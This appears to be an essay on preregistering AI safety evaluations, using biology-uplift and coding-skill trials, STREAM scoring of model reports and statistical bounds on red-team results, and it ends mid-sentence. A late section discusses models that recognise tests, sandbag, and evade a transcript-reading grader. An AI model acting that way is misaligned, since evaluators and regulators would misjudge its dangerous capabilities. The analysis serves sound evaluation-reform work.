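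Researchers can also register their predictions and publish their failures without a journal. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, Lu (2026) used an AI agent to test whether ideas from physics could make language models smaller. Lu stored predictions in a public code repository before running the pilots, and kept a catalogue from which abandoned ideas could not be removed. Lu reports that 17 of the 18 completed studies were negative, despite having expected most of the first group of ideas to work.

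Lu's paper also shows the limits of self-policing. Lu wrote software to block publication of any unregistered study, but later found that it was not connected and saw no evidence that it ever had been. One check first appeared to succeed, with a correlation of 0.52, but the correlation fell to 0.05 after Lu corrected a data error. Lu disclosed both problems. A company could run the same system, but outsiders would have to trust the company to list every study, and it would have more reason than Lu to leave some out.

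Trials with human participants look like the most promising place for developers to start. Van Miltenburg and colleagues note that preregistration adds little work when a project already needs approval from an ethics board, because the researchers have to write a similar description anyway. These trials are also slow and expensive enough to justify waiting for outside review, and developers often run them with academics, who do need publications.

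## Registered trials with human participants

Repeating a trial with people until it produces a better result is slow and expensive. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that studies how AI affects laboratory work, tested whether AI models help beginners do practical biology. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to Luca Righetti, a senior author, in a post for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

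An ethics board already requires a written protocol and must approve any changes to it, so registering a trial mostly means publishing that document. Registries also let researchers withhold sensitive details. The economists' registry lists *Skills, Mindsets, and AI* (2026), a university trial whose team submitted its plan on 19 May 2026. The entry became public eight days later without some of the information, which readers can request. A developer could show that a trial exists this way while keeping hazardous details private.

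### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on written biology tests, but it was unclear whether they could help a beginner do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note that earlier public studies with people, including one by OpenAI in 2024, had mostly tested planning and finding information. The few hands-on studies, including one by Anthropic, had been very small or short.

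Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Participants attempted five tasks using low-risk materials. Three core tasks represented the main stages of making a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

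Before participants started, the team registered its primary outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. It also registered the exact times when it would take random numbers from a public US government source to assign people to groups. This meant nobody could know the numbers in advance or redraw the groups until they looked favourable. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

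The table shows the main results. A ratio above 1 means that the AI group did better.

| Outcome | Place in the plan | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Primary | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells | Secondary | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | Secondary | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
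| Producing a harmless virus | Secondary | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | Secondary | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | Supporting | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | 0.025 |
| A typical task, from a model that pools all five | Added later | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | – |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four in the AI group and five in the internet group. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, so the trial was far too small. The AI group would have needed 13 successes, against the internet group's five, for the registered test to reach significance. The team calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

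The registered test was also one-sided, so it could have shown that AI helped beginners but not that it made them perform worse.

#### What the primary outcome ruled out

The abstract first reports no significant difference in the primary outcome and then describes the individual tasks. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, significantly more of the AI group succeeded at growing cells. Across all participants, the AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner (P = 0.02). If the team had been free to choose its main result afterwards, it could have written a much more striking paper around either finding, with a headline that AI significantly improves beginners' laboratory skills.

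The plan also helps readers judge the favourable results. With four independent secondary outcomes, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would raise the p-value of 0.025 to 0.10, before accounting for the choice of which participants to include. Hong and colleagues decided against a correction because each task measures a different skill. That is reasonable, but it makes a single significant result weaker evidence that AI helps in general.

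Because so few people finished, the team later fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. In this model, AI raised success on a typical task by an estimated factor of 1.42, although the interval included the possibility of no effect. Hong and colleagues label this analysis as post hoc, meaning they chose it after seeing the data.

They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead at 21. This result is less decisive than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts towards all the earlier ones, so a few extra people who get started can put a group ahead at many steps. For virus production, the list of steps used an easier threshold than the registered halfway milestone, which 13% of each group reached.

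Active Site's public summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that the difference on the core tasks was not significant, but puts the likely effect of AI between 0.69 and 2.4 times. That range comes from the post hoc model, while the registered analysis gives 0.24 to 2.62. The upper ends, which matter most for safety, are similar, but the narrower range leaves out much of the possibility that AI made beginners less likely to succeed.

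#### Changes to the plan and the role of developers

The team made several changes after registering the trial, including replacing the planned statistical test with one that works better when successes are rare. It registered its full analysis plan after the trial had started but before anyone analysing the data knew which group was which.

It also relaxed some of the standards for passing a task. In one case, after the trial had ended, it cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original target because participants had received too little material. The analysts still did not know who had used AI, so they could not have picked a new target that favoured one group. The paper discloses and explains all of these changes.

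Staff from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, helped with the trial's design and operations, but AI developers did not run it. One of its three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up. Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct.

However, an advisory board had to authorize publication. Its members included representatives of the Forum and another funder, along with experts in virology and security, and part of its job was to assess whether publication would be dangerous. The board approved this paper, but registration alone would not have prevented it from blocking a paper.

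### Forecasts made before the results

In August 2025, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect forecasts of the trial's results. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Median forecast for completing all three core tasks | Internet group | AI group |
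|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These forecasts make the null result more informative, because without them readers might have assumed that everyone expected beginners to fail. The overall medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. The trial's 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 points lower to 7 points higher, which excludes the predicted increase but is compatible with a smaller benefit. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the result, but each group had too few people to say much about which group predicts best.

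Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. Their median estimate of the probability of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A developer could ask its own experts a similar question before a trial, which would make it harder for them to dismiss a bad result afterwards.

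Righetti found the registered predictions very useful, but warns that trials like this one take too long for AI companies' release schedules. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out during the eight-week trial. Developers have since released many more, so the results provide little information about the models people use now.

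Righetti proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check what the quicker tests for each release mean. This would work only if a company could tighten its safeguards after a release, which it can't do once it has published a model's weights. In Righetti's view, skilled staff are a bigger obstacle than money, since one leading biology benchmark cost $2.9 million, more than the trial. A regular schedule would also help prevent selective reporting, because outsiders would notice a missing trial.

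Trials can also underestimate what a model enables people to do. Righetti points out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped them diagnose what had gone wrong. People outside a trial may have months to learn such uses. A registration can specify how much training participants receive, but it cannot show whether that amount is realistic.

### Learning to code and write with AI

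The laboratory trial was mostly independent of the developers whose models it tested. Anthropic's study of coding skills, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), was closer to a developer-run safety study. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship. They studied whether programmers learn less when AI helps them, which matters for safety if people are to check code that AI writes.

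In one trial, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic reports average scores of 50% for the group that had the assistant and 67% for the group without it.

The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.010), although its reported size varies slightly. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is 15 percentage points, not 17. The smaller figure fits better with Anthropic's chart, which shows about 65% for the group without AI. The paper's figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 27 percentage points, so the harm to learning could be slight or severe.

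#### How they described the result for speed

The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average (P = 0.391), which Anthropic accurately describes as a slight gain that did not reach statistical significance. The paper also says that the results "do not conclusively find a speed up or slow down", but elsewhere it tries to explain "the lack of AI productivity improvement", as if the study had shown that there was none.

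The study was too small to show that. A two-minute gap with this p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly 3 minutes slower with AI to 7 minutes faster, so AI might have saved people a quarter of their time. The time limit may also have hidden part of the benefit, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time, while everyone with AI finished.

The four pilots that Shen and Tamkin ran complicate this result further. They included 186 people in total, more than three times as many as the main study. In the first two, between a quarter and about a third of the people who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the last pilot, with 20 people, AI users were significantly faster and scored significantly lower on the quiz.

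In that pilot, people without AI lost time on basic Python syntax, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main study. This was a sensible change because they wanted to measure how well people learned the new library, but it probably also helped people without AI catch up on speed. Shen and Tamkin disclose all of this in the paper, but readers who saw only the registered study would miss it.

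#### Comparing the registration with the paper

According to the paper, Shen and Tamkin submitted the quiz's marking scheme before the experiment and set rules in advance for disqualifying people. This matters because researchers can easily adjust a quiz result through marking and exclusions. They disqualified one participant under those rules, for leaving four questions blank. They based the sample size on half the effect seen in the last pilot, because small pilots tend to exaggerate effects.

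In the main text, Shen and Tamkin treat quiz scores and completion time as the two outcomes, but they don't say whether the registration made one of them primary. If it did not, they could have led with whichever came out better, though this hardly matters here because they give both results in the abstract. The first version of the paper also had a wrong link to the registration, which they corrected four days later.

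The paper labels its breakdown of quiz scores by question type as "not pre-registered". The researchers were less careful with another exploratory analysis, in which they watched screen recordings and sorted AI users into six groups by their behaviour. Three of the groups, including people who asked only conceptual questions, scored 65% or more. The researchers conclude in the abstract that these patterns of behaviour "preserve learning outcomes", which suggests that using AI in the right way prevents the harm.

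The evidence for that message is weak, though the message would help a company that sells AI. The groups had two to seven members. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked thoughtful questions might have done well anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that this analysis cannot establish cause and effect.

#### Whose product looked bad?

The assistant in the trial ran on GPT-4o, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. A software engineer remarks in *Opinionated Read*, a critical review on sicpers.info, that this subtly makes the message about a competitor's product. The point is fair, but Anthropic also sells coding assistants, and Shen and Tamkin expect tools that do more of the work to harm learning even more. Anthropic therefore published a result that was unwelcome for its business, although the trial did not directly test its own model.

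The review also objects that the paper omits details needed to repeat the study, including which coding platform it used and the assistant's full instructions. A detailed registration could provide them.

The author then searches the results too, and argues from one chart that the least experienced programmers became much faster with AI without learning less. That group had only four people, two with AI and two without. Readers can pick out favourable subgroups as easily as researchers can, and a registered plan gives others a reason to discount such findings.

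#### Other trials by or with developers

A trial with a co-author from Microsoft Research had the opposite result to Shen and Tamkin's. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, randomly assigned people to practise writing with or without AI. Those who had used AI improved more on a test the next day, although members of the public had predicted the opposite. The two trials do not necessarily conflict, because they taught different skills and Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz immediately.

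The abstract of *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), another version of the paper, describes a second, preregistered experiment that replicated the finding. The experiment also compared AI users with people who only saw an AI-written cover letter and could not edit it. The AI users did "no better", which suggests that the benefit came from seeing a good example. This null result is arguably the most useful part of the work, though it needs a confidence interval.

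OpenAI's trial with the MIT Media Lab, which registered its research questions, shows why registration is useful even in a large study. Fang and colleagues combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation, and measured four main outcomes. Comparing every pair of the nine combinations on each outcome would take 144 tests, of which about seven would be significant by chance if nothing had any effect. The researchers label some findings exploratory, including that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it.

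### Why published trials cannot reveal the missing ones

Anthropic published evidence that AI can harm learning, and OpenAI published results suggesting that heavy chatbot use is associated with loneliness. Developers therefore sometimes publish unwelcome results from trials with people. These cases don't show how often this happens, because outsiders know about the trials only through the papers. Checking each paper against its registration would not reveal a trial whose results the company never published.

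A registry can reveal missing trials only if the public can see that they were registered. AsPredicted, which Active Site used, lets researchers keep an entry private indefinitely, so a team could register a trial there, abandon it and leave no public trace. The OSF, where Shen and Tamkin registered, makes hidden registrations public after four years, by which time a company may have replaced the model tested many times. The economists' registry suits developers better because it lists a trial soon after submission, even if some details stay private.

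Trials with people also leave records outside the company, with the ethics boards that approved the protocols and the recruitment firms that found the participants. An auditor could compare those records with the company's publications.

This would still miss much of what companies learn about their users. A developer can show different versions of a chatbot to millions of customers and compare what they do. These tests cost little to repeat and often need no outside partner. In the US, a company that pays for its own research may have no legal duty to seek ethics approval. It could learn from such a test that a new version makes people more dependent, without ever having written a protocol that outsiders could ask to see.

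## Tests for dangerous capabilities and what a null result shows

Most tests in a model report involve no human participants, so no ethics board or recruitment firm has a record of them. Developers can register these tests and also the argument that the model is safe to release, in which staff interpret the scores.

### From test scores to a safety conclusion

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list ways in which a model could cause serious harm, then design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. They use prompts, tools or extra training to bring out the model's ability to do these tasks, which is called elicitation. If the model succeeds, the developer adds safeguards or holds back the release. If it fails, the developer concludes that it is probably not dangerous.

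That conclusion is sound only if the evaluators thought of all the relevant threats, if a model that fails the proxy task would also fail the dangerous one, and if elicitation brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the developers cannot justify them. They think the assumptions are easier to justify for misuse by people than for a model acting on its own, which might find methods no human would consider.

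Staff can also change the conclusion after seeing the scores. Suppose a model beats human experts on three of five biology tests. The company could say that those three tests cover only textbook knowledge and the other two are more realistic. It could compare the model with its predecessor instead of experts, and report a small increase. Or it could decide that its threshold was meant to cover something narrower. Any of these arguments might be right, but readers cannot tell whether the company would have made the same argument if the scores had been reversed.

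Companies do revise their thresholds. Anthropic (2023) introduced the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its thresholds, and five versions took effect between February and July 2026. The May version changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, to match the threat more closely, according to the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists that change and an updated threshold for automated AI research. In a post titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objected that the new weapons threshold covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts and leaves out other ways the model might help.

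Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with most new versions, so anyone can see what changed and when. This is much better than revising silently, and nothing suggests that the company moved a threshold to let a model pass. But the comparisons don't show which test scores staff had already seen when they wrote the changes.

### STREAM and falsification conditions

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under criterion 6.ii, a company that concludes a model is below a risk threshold has to state falsification conditions, meaning the combination of test results that would have put the model above the threshold. For full credit, the company also has to state whether it registered these conditions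 beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company that sends its rule to the UK and US government institutes before testing. The company will move the model to a higher risk tier if at least three of these five things happen:

- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- Access to the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points.
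- The red team gets past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts.
- Internal tests find a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks the model needs stricter safeguards.

Under this rule, a model could beat experts on every benchmark and improve novices' performance by 50 points, yet stay in the lower tier because it met only two conditions. Registration would not fix that, but it would let the institutes object before anyone knew which models would benefit. A company could still change its interpretation later if it disclosed the change.

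The criterion requires a company only to state whether it registered its interpretation, so even a company that answered "no" could arguably get full credit.

### Three model reports from 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM standard. All three had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that scoring required judgement. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalizing them.

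For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly, and for eight, at least one met it fully. These totals overstate how well each company did, because they use the best example from any report. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form biology questions. The same count never exceeded 11 of 23 for any test in the Opus 4 report, or 5 of 19 for any test in the Gemini report.

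None of the reports gave concrete falsification conditions. OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. Reed and colleagues wanted the companies to also explain how different results would have combined to raise the risk level.

The reports also left out information that readers needed to interpret the scores. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison favours Gemini because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing even a redacted example, so readers could not tell whether it tested recall or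 planning.

#### The virology test

The o3 report included a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models a harder format in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

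A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology, but o3 scored 9 points higher on the harder format. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI probably did not choose the easier format to hide an improvement, since SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out.

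A registered plan would have shown that OpenAI chose the format in advance, but it would not have made the format any more informative. A good plan would also require staff to check that a test can tell apart two models already known to differ in ability.

### Assessments of reports from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a STREAM scoring of reports from 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression in 2025 that reporting was becoming more detailed, but more recent assessments are mixed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, five leading companies have published fuller safety frameworks, but these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who makes decisions.

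Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organizations in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published evaluations. But key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety findings. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure anyone can currently observe.

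In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR judged that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, and METR criticized the survey's sample size, framing and the level of detail in its questions. If Anthropic had preregistered the survey and stated which answers would count as a warning, reviewers could have raised these problems before it collected any answers.

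Models have also become too capable for a common way of ruling out danger, which is to show that they score below human experts. In April 2026 SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they exceeded all the expert scores on its fixed biology questions. Two months later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* described the next model as highly capable on every biology benchmark it ran. Developers can no longer expect a null result from such tests, so they have to argue from more realistic tasks. SecureBio found the evidence from those tasks less conclusive for GPT-5.5, and companies have more room to interpret the results.

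### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose testers make n independent attempts to get a harmful answer from a model, and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

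After 300 attempts with no harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

Kaur (2026) uses this reasoning in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to work out which claims a benchmark can support. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, which the table treats as independent.

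| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts reveal none | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A clean result on AdvBench is good evidence against a harm that occurs in 1% of answers and almost no evidence against one that occurs in 0.01%. Kaur puts this in terms of belief by comparing a dangerous rate p with an acceptable rate of half that. A clean result multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

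[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 prompts and a dangerous rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio is about 0.07, so someone who began with even odds should now think there is about a 7% chance that the model is dangerous. With a dangerous rate of 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only from 50% to about 44%.

A developer or regulator can use the same formula to decide how many prompts a test needs. Suppose releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe before testing. Kaur's rule then requires a clean result to cut the odds of danger to a hundredth, which takes 915 prompts for a dangerous rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

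The plan has to specify the acceptable rate of harmful answers as well as the dangerous one. If "acceptable" meant a rate of zero, 520 prompts without a harmful answer would multiply the odds that the rate is 0.1% by 0.59 instead of 0.77, and the same result would look more reassuring.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, set its safety criterion in advance. To pass on safety, its experiment needed a 95% upper bound on the false admission rate of no more than 20%, counted by physical component. By the formula above, 14 components with no false admissions would be enough. The protocol reports safety separately from other results, so good performance elsewhere cannot make up for a safety failure.

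#### Related prompts

The bound of 3/n assumes independent attempts, but people often write test prompts as variations on a few templates. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same template. With 300 prompts, 25 per template and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 88, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends modeling the correlation for the final figure.

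Anthropic's report on Claude 2 shows why it matters whether a study counts prompts or answers. According to Kaur, Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts and sampled five answers to each. It reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, had produced an answer worse than a standard refusal (95% interval, 0.3% to 3.1%). Users receive individual answers, but Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

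#### Showing that a new model is no worse

A developer that wants to claim its new model is no more dangerous than the last one needs an equivalence test, as in the invented chatbot trial. The top of the 90% interval for the increase must be below a margin set in advance.

Suppose the old and new models both have a true success rate of 10% on a dangerous task, and the developer would tolerate an increase of up to 5 percentage points. With 200 attempts per model, the standard error of the difference is 3 points, so the top of the confidence interval is 4.9 points above the observed difference. To pass, the new model would have to score no more than about 0.1 points above the old one, which would happen only about half the time. The developer would need about 445 attempts per model for an 80% chance of passing.

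An equivalence test can still give false reassurance if the underlying test is too easy. If the virology test had 300 questions and the two models' scores varied independently, the tie at 59% would have ruled out an increase of more than about 7 points. The increase on the harder format was 9 points.

### Adaptive red-teaming

Skilled red-teamers read each answer and change their approach, so their attempts depend on one another. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. If a team sends 300 prompts in 10 separate campaigns and all of them fail, the upper bound on the share of campaigns that would succeed is 26%. Counting the 300 prompts as independent trials would give a bound of 1%.

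Testers can still learn more from one campaign than from thousands of fixed prompts if the campaign reliably distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones. Kaur gives an invented example in which a campaign gets a harmful answer from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds that a model is dangerous to one-ninth of what they were. A fixed benchmark designed to detect a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much. But if the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, even five failures in a row would be weaker evidence than the single failure in the original example.

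Testers can estimate how often their method detects a dangerous ability by trying it on a model known to have that ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the detection rate. Without that rate, readers cannot judge how strongly a red team's null result suggests that the ability is absent.

Outside attackers may also have far more time than a red team and try a wider variety of methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. It warns that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. An upper bound on the attack success rate, calculated from failed attempts, applies only to similar attempts, and a new method could succeed much more often.

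### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Larger samples do not solve this, because if a model deliberately fails 30,000 times instead of 300, the calculated bound shrinks while the danger stays the same. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

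Trying the method on a model known to be dangerous helps less here too. If that model did not suspect a test and the new one does, the method's success rate on the known model will overstate how well it works on the new one.

Developers can look for signs of sandbagging. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a "lightweight" check, in which an AI grader read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. Even if the grader had flagged none of them, up to 0.3% of all transcripts could contain sandbagging that it would recognize. The check would also miss a model that sandbagged without mentioning it in its visible reasoning, which is thezvi's main objection. Developers could at least preregister what share of suspicious transcripts would make the test inconclusive, so that staff could not choose that threshold after seeing the results.

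### Proposals and practice

Kaur proposes that developers register the categories of harm, the rates a test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. Developers would then publish the number of trials, the number of harmful results, the unit they counted and the strongest claim the evidence supports. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator.

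Kaur asks for registration before the decision to release a model, but that is too late because staff may have seen every score by then. They need to register before the first test.

#### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that collects scattered test results and shows what information is missing. The researchers based it on a preregistered review of 52 papers about evaluation practice. Their framework includes preregistration, but the cards do not record decisions made before a test. They leave those decisions to separate registries, where a developer would have to file its plan, because the tool gathers information that is already public and they feared that extra forms would discourage people from using it.

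The tool covers about 102,000 results from 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a sampling setting, was missing. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported on the same test, developers never supplied the full set of details, and outside groups did so in 16.6% of cases. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have nothing to check a developer's score against. These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, and reporting on hazard tests could be better or worse.

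#### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute says that it preregisters its evaluations. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, describes how staff write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft report before they start setting up the model for testing. The plan covers the tasks, comparison scores, scoring rules, analysis and the kind of headline statements to expect. It includes guidelines for elicitation, but staff work out the final prompts and settings only after they have access to the model. They tune these on one set of tasks and test the model on another, so that the tuning does not inflate the score.

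The institute gives practical reasons for this, mainly that testers have little time before a release and reviewers need a chance to comment. It does not mention filing the plans in a public registry. Its own research directors and external advisers can hold staff to a plan, but readers of a published evaluation cannot compare it with the plan. The procedure shows that detailed planning is possible even close to a release. The institute says its quickest automated tests take a few days to run, and one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.

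The institute also hoped to eventually define in advance which results would put a model above each capability threshold, in effect registering falsification conditions.

### Registered forecasts of a model's abilities

A developer can also register a prediction of how capable a model will be. OpenAI did an early version of this with GPT-4. In its March 2023 technical report, it said that before training finished, it had used much smaller models to register predictions of GPT-4's performance on a set of programming problems. The predictions were mostly accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before training future large models.

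Those predictions were about programming problems that smaller models could already sometimes solve. Dangerous abilities may be harder to predict, because small models may score zero until a larger one suddenly succeeds. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators have no established record of forecasting such abilities accurately.

STREAM also asks, under criterion 6.iii, for a model report to forecast how performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use the model. For full credit, the report must explain the forecast and estimate when a model in the same family might reach a risk threshold. If a model did much better than its developer had predicted, outsiders would have a reason to ask for further tests, even if it had not crossed the threshold.

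### Would a fixed plan miss unknown dangers?

Testers cannot list every danger in advance, so a plan that restricted them to listed tasks could make them miss something important. The UK institute sometimes gives its red-teamers only a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, to see what a model will do. Reed and colleagues also accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a rigid rule, since the science is young. They suggest that developers publish an indicative, non-binding list of results that would signal a higher risk than expected.

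This would be an improvement, but it would barely constrain a company that can reinterpret every result. A better approach is to register the decision rule, stating which results would raise the risk level, while letting red-teamers try anything they like. An unexpected danger could also raise the level, but the company could lower it in response to unexpected good news only if it disclosed the change and an outside reviewer agreed.

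A one-sided rule would produce more false alarms. If red-teamers search widely enough, they will find some answers that look alarming but turn out to be wrong or harmless. The company could have experts check those answers and repeat the attack on new prompts, though this would cause some delay.

The plan also needs to set a minimum effort for the search. Otherwise a company could keep its decision rule but search less, and a red team that stops after an afternoon is unlikely to find anything that triggers the rule. The plan could specify the number of independent campaigns, the hours and tools available to each, and how often the same method has to succeed on a model known to be dangerous.

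When an unforeseen danger appears, someone has to judge whether it is serious enough to delay the release, because no rule can set that threshold in advance. The plan should name a person to make that judgment who does not answer to the team that wants to release the model.

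## Promises to publish whatever is found

A company can register a hazard test, follow its plan exactly and still not publish the result. A commitment to publish can prevent this only if it is specific enough for an outsider to show that the company has broken it. A general statement that the company values openness is too vague, because no withheld result could contradict it.

### Terms of a usable commitment

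The company has to say which studies its promise covers. If it promises to publish its "safety studies", staff could describe the hypothetical chatbot trial as research on user preferences and leave it out. The scope should therefore depend on what a study measures, whatever the team calls it. Developers also run too many automated tests to write a paper on each. They could publish a full report on every trial with people and every test that supports a release or a public claim, and list each remaining test on one line of a public table.

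If a promise to publish takes effect only when the main study begins, a manager can cancel the project after a bad pilot without breaking it. The deadline for publishing should run from a date the company can't easily move, not from the completion of the analysis. US law gives sponsors of clinical trials a year to report results, but an AI company may have replaced the model it studied by then.

The promise needs to specify the minimum a report must contain. Otherwise, the company could keep it by publishing a single sentence about the 170 people who remained after exclusions. The promise also needs a short, closed list of reasons for delaying or editing a report. Staff may have good reasons to remove a participant's name or instructions for an attack, but an exception for "sensitive information" could cover almost any bad result.

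A short clause could read:
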